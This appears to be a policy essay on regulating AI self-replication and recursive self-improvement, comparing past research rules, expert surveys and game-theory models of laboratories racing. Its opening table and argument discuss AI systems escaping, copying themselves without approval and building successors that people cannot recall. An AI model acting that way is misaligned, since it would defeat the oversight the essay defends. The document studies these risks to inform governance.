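| Premise | Self-replication | Recursive self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People may be unable to recall the system | Holds for small models on poorly defended machines | Holds if someone steals the model, it escapes, or staff can't tell when to stop it |
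| 2. Warning may be too short | No longer a forecast, since the ability already exists | Plausible but disputed |
| 3. Rules are easier to adopt early | Still holds, because few businesses need unapproved copies | Mostly too late, because leading companies' plans depend on it |
| 4. Harm can begin in research | Holds | Holds, and faults may pass to later models |
| 5. Restraint costs less than the loss | Holds for a ban on unapproved copying | Depends on the rule |

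The case for a rule against self-replication is strong and doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. Researchers know roughly what they would be forbidding, and a ban on unapproved copies outside named machines would interfere with very little legitimate work. The rule would still be preemptive, because the ability exists but no AI system is known to have spread out of control.

The argument supports narrow rules on recursive self-improvement, such as requiring a person who understands the evidence to approve each large training run. It does not justify a ban on all AI assistance, which would be expensive and would also stop safety work.

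Burtsev's model also gives some support to a waiting period like Amodei's. In the model, a delay doesn't change R_AI, but it limits how fast gains can build on one another. When research is very fast, a small gain grows by at most a factor of R_AI in each development cycle. If R_AI is 1.2 and a cycle takes 40 days, the gain can grow about fivefold in a year. If a 60-day wait lengthens the cycle to 100 days, the gain can only about double. This rule would also be relatively easy to correct, because a company or government could shorten the wait if it proved unnecessary.

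## Why the rules came late and bind few: the cases compared

The table compares the main attempts since 1974 to set rules for research on things that might copy or improve themselves, along with the laws that now apply to general AI.

| Rule | Author | Whom it binds | Trigger | Enforcer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA rules, 1974–76 | Biologists, then the NIH | Laboratories with NIH money | A planned experiment of a listed type | The NIH, through grants | Laboratories complied, and the NIH later relaxed the rules |
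| Nanotechnology guidelines, 1999–2006 | Foresight Institute | Nobody | A design for a replicator | None | Never tested |
| Self-improvement counter, 2001 | Yudkowsky | Nobody | A set number of improvements | None | Apparently never required |
| Asilomar principle 22, 2017 | Conference participants | Nobody | A system designed to improve or copy itself | None | Thousands of signatures |
| ACM and AAAI codes, 2018–19 | Professional societies | Members | A reported breach | The societies, by expulsion | ACM expelled a member for corrupting peer review |
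| Pledge to pause, 2023 | Anthropic | Anthropic | A dangerous ability without safeguards | Anthropic | Withdrawn in 2026 |
| Beijing red lines, 2024 | Chinese and Western scientists | Nobody | An ability to copy or improve itself without approval | Governments, if they agree | No international agreement |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | European Union | Companies that sell or use AI in the EU | Mostly sale or use, plus a computing threshold | European Commission and national regulators | Binding, but exempts most research |
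| SB 53, 2025 | California | Large frontier developers | Internal use and safety incidents | The state, through fines | Binding, but cannot stop training |
| White House accord, 2026 | Trump and six companies | The six, voluntarily | Deadlines | None | Companies set dates for audits and controls |

Principles for AI research appeared early and in large numbers. Weld and Etzioni called for a safety law for software agents in 1994, and researchers had counted 84 sets of AI principles by 2019. But few of the groups that wrote them could make anyone comply. The EU and California can enforce their rules, though neither can stop a training run. By contrast, the NIH could in effect stop an experiment by refusing to fund it. The question is therefore why so few rules on AI research came with a body that could enforce them.

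### Disbelief that general AI was near

Disbelief accounts for a lot of the early delay, including the AAAI panel's lack of urgency in 2009. Conitzer remembers three groups at Asilomar in 2017: people from the technology industry, academic AI researchers like himself, and futurists. When he sat down at a table, his neighbour opened by asking when he expected the intelligence explosion. The academics disliked such questions. Their field had gone through "AI winters", when it was known for promising more than it could deliver, and they had learned to talk about rigorous results instead.

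The divide was still there eight years later. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had left one, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from non-profits. Everyone at a frontier company said that discussions about AI that improves itself were regular and encouraged at work. A PhD student said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

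Belief that AI could improve itself wasn't enough to secure strict rules. Company staff take self-improvement most seriously, and the companies did write thresholds for it, but Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause in the year when self-improvement looked closest.

Comparing biologists in 1974 with AI researchers in 2009 suggests that doubt about whether a technology is possible delays rules more than doubt about its danger. Many of the biologists suspected that the danger was minimal, but none doubted that the experiments were possible, because colleagues were already planning them. The AI researchers doubted that anyone would build general AI at all. That excuse has mostly gone. Conitzer says it is now very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers are sure AI won't manage soon.

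### A field without a profession

Many sets of AI principles resemble those of medical ethics, which doctors do largely follow. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, gives four reasons why the same approach may not work in AI:

1. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a fiduciary duty, which means they must put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient, and a company's main fiduciary duty is to its shareholders.
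2. Medicine has developed its norms over centuries, often after terrible failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no shared history of this kind.
3. Medicine has tested ways of turning principles into practice, such as ethics committees and precedents from earlier cases. AI developers have to decide for themselves what a word like "fair" requires.
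4. A doctor who breaks the rules can face a malpractice suit or lose their licence. A programmer whom ACM or IEEE expels can carry on programming.

On the first two points of this list, molecular biologists in 1974 were not much better placed than AI developers. They had no patient either, and recombinant DNA was too new to have a history. But they did have containment levels, which turned a principle into laboratory practice, and a funder that could punish a breach. So the third and fourth differences probably matter most, and a field can make up for them without becoming a profession. Mittelstadt also cites a meta-analysis in which the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes worked only when organisations made them part of their culture and actively enforced them.

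*The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai, 2021) proposes making AI development a profession, with a mandatory licence for anyone who develops AI of medium or high risk. The paper describes developers who discover that a hiring tool discriminates against minorities. Fixing it would make the product perform worse, and if they complain, their managers may threaten to replace them. Each developer would like AI to be ethical but also needs a job, so the tool goes ahead. With mandatory licences, every possible replacement would be under the same ethical code and would lose their licence for breaking it, so the threat to replace a developer would be empty.

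The proposal would protect people like Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over what he called a race to self-improving superintelligence. His post went viral, but one resignation does not stop a company's research. The research might stop if every qualified engineer had to refuse the same work.

Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, so a company could replace an engineer who refuses a task with an AI agent, which has no licence to lose. Strümke and colleagues could not easily have foreseen this difficulty in 2021. A licensing law would have to require a licensed person to approve the agents' work, and it would need a code setting out what to refuse. Strümke and colleagues accept that even deciding who counts as an AI developer is hard.

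They expect the solution to spread upwards, because a company can't do unethical work if it can't find anyone to do it. Mittelstadt also supports licences for developers of high-risk systems, but he warns that professional codes direct attention to unethical individuals and away from the businesses that employ them. His warning seems right for general AI, because executives decide whether a model should help to build its successor.

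### Who pays for the research

The lack of a single funder is a better explanation, since the NIH enforced its guidelines mainly by attaching conditions to grants. But private biotechnology companies mostly followed the guidelines too, although they didn't have to. A dominant funder can apparently set a standard that others find awkward to ignore. AI has no such funder, and the companies that pay for the largest training runs set their own standards.

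The move into companies also made the research harder to see. Of the 20 participants who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep in-house any models that can do AI research, and only a fifth expected a public release. (The paper's abstract gives a higher count, 17 of all 25, for a broader question about advanced coding and research systems.) The main reasons participants gave for secrecy were that a public model would help competitors and that chips serving customers can't run experiments. One participant thought that $100,000 of computing power might do as much research as $1 million in salaries.

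The need to raise money can also discourage secrecy. A start-up founder told Field and colleagues that people overestimate the chance of secrecy, because AI companies must show investors growing revenue to raise billions more.

The move into companies should have made it easier to set rules. Only a handful of organisations can afford the largest training runs, so a government knows whom to regulate, and the White House can meet six chief executives at once. The move therefore explains why universities, conferences and funders lost their influence, but not why governments were so slow to replace them.

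### No agreed line

One reason for governments' slowness may be that experts could not tell them where to draw the line. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, 20 of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Yet they were split on red lines, which the interviewers defined as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments. Even supporters saw three problems:

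- **A precise line may miss the danger.** A ban on models that score above 90 percent on a coding test would be easy to apply, but a model might pass the test and still have no idea which experiments are worth running. Fifteen of the participants separated having research ideas from carrying them out, and most tests measure the second.
- **Someone has to check.** A researcher at a frontier company called verification "a nightmare". Some participants thought that enforcement would take authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance.
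- **The timing is hard to get right.** An early line could block useful work, while a late one would be useless. Another company researcher expected any threshold chosen now to look "pretty silly" in hindsight.

Almost all the participants favoured more transparency, and five clearly preferred it to fixed thresholds, often saying so without being asked. They suggested mandatory reports on how far companies had automated their research, and more outside knowledge of the models companies use internally. Such rules are probably the easiest to agree on because nobody has to stop anything. One former company researcher made a good argument for fixed thresholds, the cruder option, calling a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A company can dispute an inspector's judgement about a report more easily than a fixed limit.

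The study is better evidence about the arguments than about how many researchers hold them. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, but only 25 (14 percent) took part. They found ten of the 25 through referrals or contacts from an AI safety training programme, which may have favoured people who were already worried. One author devised the categories alone, and they used the AI model Claude to sort participants' positions for the charts.

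A badly placed line can also lose potential supporters. Dean Ball wants people to stay in control of AI development but opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI. In *Iron Makes Iron*, he compares the wider campaign against recursive self-improvement to a climate movement that went from opposing carbon emissions to opposing growth.

Still, the biologists had no agreed line at first either. They ranked the hazards partly by guesswork, banned some experiments and moved the limits later. Anthropic and OpenAI have also written numerical thresholds for faster research. The difficulty of drawing a line therefore doesn't explain why there are so few rules, though it does explain why early ones will be crude.

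### Agreement among experts

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) asked 92 experts in April and May 2023 what companies trying to build general AI should do. Fifty-one replied, about half of them from those companies. They rated 50 practices from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and the average rating was 1.39. A majority agreed with every practice except notifying rivals before deploying a powerful model.

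| Practice | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment | 1.9 |
| Commission outside audits of models | 1.8 |
| Pause development if a model has sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 1.6 |
| Register large training runs with a government body | 1.1 |
| Treat internal use of a model like external deployment | 1.0 |
| Let researchers from rival companies examine models before deployment | 0.7 |
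| Avoid deploying models much more capable than any existing one | 0.6 |
| Notify rival companies before deployment | 0.4 |

This evidence suggests that, three years before the White House accord, experts already agreed on most of what a rule would contain. Company staff were, if anything, more supportive than the academics and campaigners, averaging 1.54 across all the practices. They were somewhat less supportive of pausing (1.4, against 1.9 for everyone else), but the sample was too small for that difference to be statistically significant.

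Schuett and colleagues suspect that their abstract wording raised agreement. "Sufficiently dangerous" is as easy to support as the "strict" measures in the Asilomar principles. The researchers also didn't ask when companies should adopt each practice, and they chose experts mostly from people who already worked on safety and governance. However, registering a training run is fairly concrete, and the average respondent supported that too. There was enough agreement in 2023 to require audits and registration, though probably not enough to say when a company must stop.

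The survey shows what respondents believed companies should do, but their employers had not promised to do it. At a workshop during the survey, 21 experts discussed the obstacles. Some were a lack of definitions and tests, but others would remain even if everyone agreed on the best practice. Companies might accept lower profits only if their rivals did too, or they might race because they feared that someone less responsible would win. An agreement between rivals could raise antitrust concerns, and people who sue a company could use its own records of risks as evidence.

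### A race between two laboratories

A simple game shows how two laboratories can agree that both should wait and still not wait. Each chooses either to wait or to take a risky step, such as letting its models build their successors.

- If both hold, each gets 4.
- If one runs alone, there is a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. Otherwise the runner gets 10 and the other gets nothing.
- If both run, they cut corners and the risk rises to 25 percent. Otherwise each gets 5.
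- A catastrophe costs each laboratory L.

A laboratory that runs alone has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1L, or 9 − 0.1L. The one that holds back has an expected payoff of −0.1L, since it would suffer a catastrophe too but can't win the prize. If both run, each has an expected payoff of 0.75 × 5 − 0.25L, or 3.75 − 0.25L.

Suppose the other laboratory holds. Running is better if 9 − 0.1L is more than 4, which is true when L is below 50. Now suppose the other laboratory runs. Running is better if 3.75 − 0.25L is more than −0.1L, which is true when L is below 25. There are therefore three cases:

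| L | Run alone | Hold while the other runs | Both run | Both hold | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 | −2 | −1.25 | 4 | Run, whatever the other does |
| 40 | 5 | −4 | −6.25 | 4 | Run if the other holds, and hold if the other runs |
| 60 | 3 | −6 | −11.25 | 4 | Hold, whatever the other does |

When L is below 25, both laboratories run, though both would do better if both held. At L = 20, for example, each gets −1.25 instead of 4. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. When L is between 25 and 50, each laboratory wants the other to hold, and each may try to look so committed to running that its rival gives up. When L is above 50, neither runs, even without a rule.

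Rivalry therefore leads to a race only if the laboratories think a catastrophe is fairly unlikely or not too harmful. Take two laboratories that both put L at 60. If one of them thinks the risks are half as great as stated, it expects 6.5 from running alone, so it runs. The other laboratory holds back but bears the risk anyway. This is a problem because beliefs differ so much. Participants who knew Chinese AI research told Field and colleagues that people there were widely sceptical of an intelligence explosion, although this evidence comes from very few interviews.

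A company's own L may also be too low, because its owners can't lose more than they invested, however much damage it does to everyone else. And a laboratory that considers itself the careful one, as most companies probably do, may reject the assumption that a second runner adds risk. If it believes that joining the race would cut the risk from 10 percent to 8, it will join once its rival runs, however large L is.

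In the game, an enforcer can make holding the better choice in every case by penalizing running. The NIH's threat to withdraw grants was such a penalty. A penalty of more than 3 is enough at L = 20, and more than 1 is enough at L = 40, so laboratories that already fear the danger need a smaller penalty.

### Candles in a flammable house

Conitzer reached a similar conclusion in November 2026 with his own game. Each of two players can start recursive self-improvement, which is worth 1 to the player who starts it and does expected damage r to each player. He first assumes that the risks add up, so the expected damage to each player is 2r if both start.

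If r is below 1/2, both players start and both benefit. If r is between 1/2 and 1, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. At r = 3/4, for example, each gets −1/2 when each could have had 0 if neither had started. If r is above 1, starting harms even the player who starts, and neither should. Conitzer notes that most people at the FAR.AI event would put r much higher than 3/2. Anyone who agrees with them can't explain the race as rational competition between people who share their view of the danger.

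He then assumes that the risks don't add up, perhaps because self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which. A second attempt would then add no risk. With r at 3/2, neither player would start alone, but if the other has already started, holding back gives −3/2 and joining in gives −1/2. The two stable outcomes are that neither player starts or that both do. This is a stag hunt, a game in which the players do best by cooperating, but only if each can count on the other.

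Conitzer compares AI companies to two tenants who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one tenant's candles will burn the house down anyway, the other might as well enjoy their own. It would be odd for two sensible people to end up in this position, and he thinks the most likely reason is habit. The tenants used to light tiny candles, which did no harm, and they kept expecting each other to light candles when the shops had only very large ones left. Likewise, AI companies got used to everyone pushing ahead when the models were weaker.

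The two-laboratory game has no stag hunt because its second runner adds more risk (15 percentage points) than the first (10). That assumption is reasonable if the danger comes mainly from cutting corners in a race. If the danger comes from a flaw in the method that every laboratory uses, the risks overlap and Conitzer's second version fits better. He thinks the truth is probably between his two versions.

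The difference affects what a rule has to do. In the stag hunt, each laboratory will hold if it is confident that the other is holding, so inspections might be enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, a laboratory that knows its rival is holding still does better by running, and only a penalty will stop it. Conitzer doesn't think anyone understands the risks well enough yet to say what r is. Until someone can, an agreement would need both inspections and penalties.
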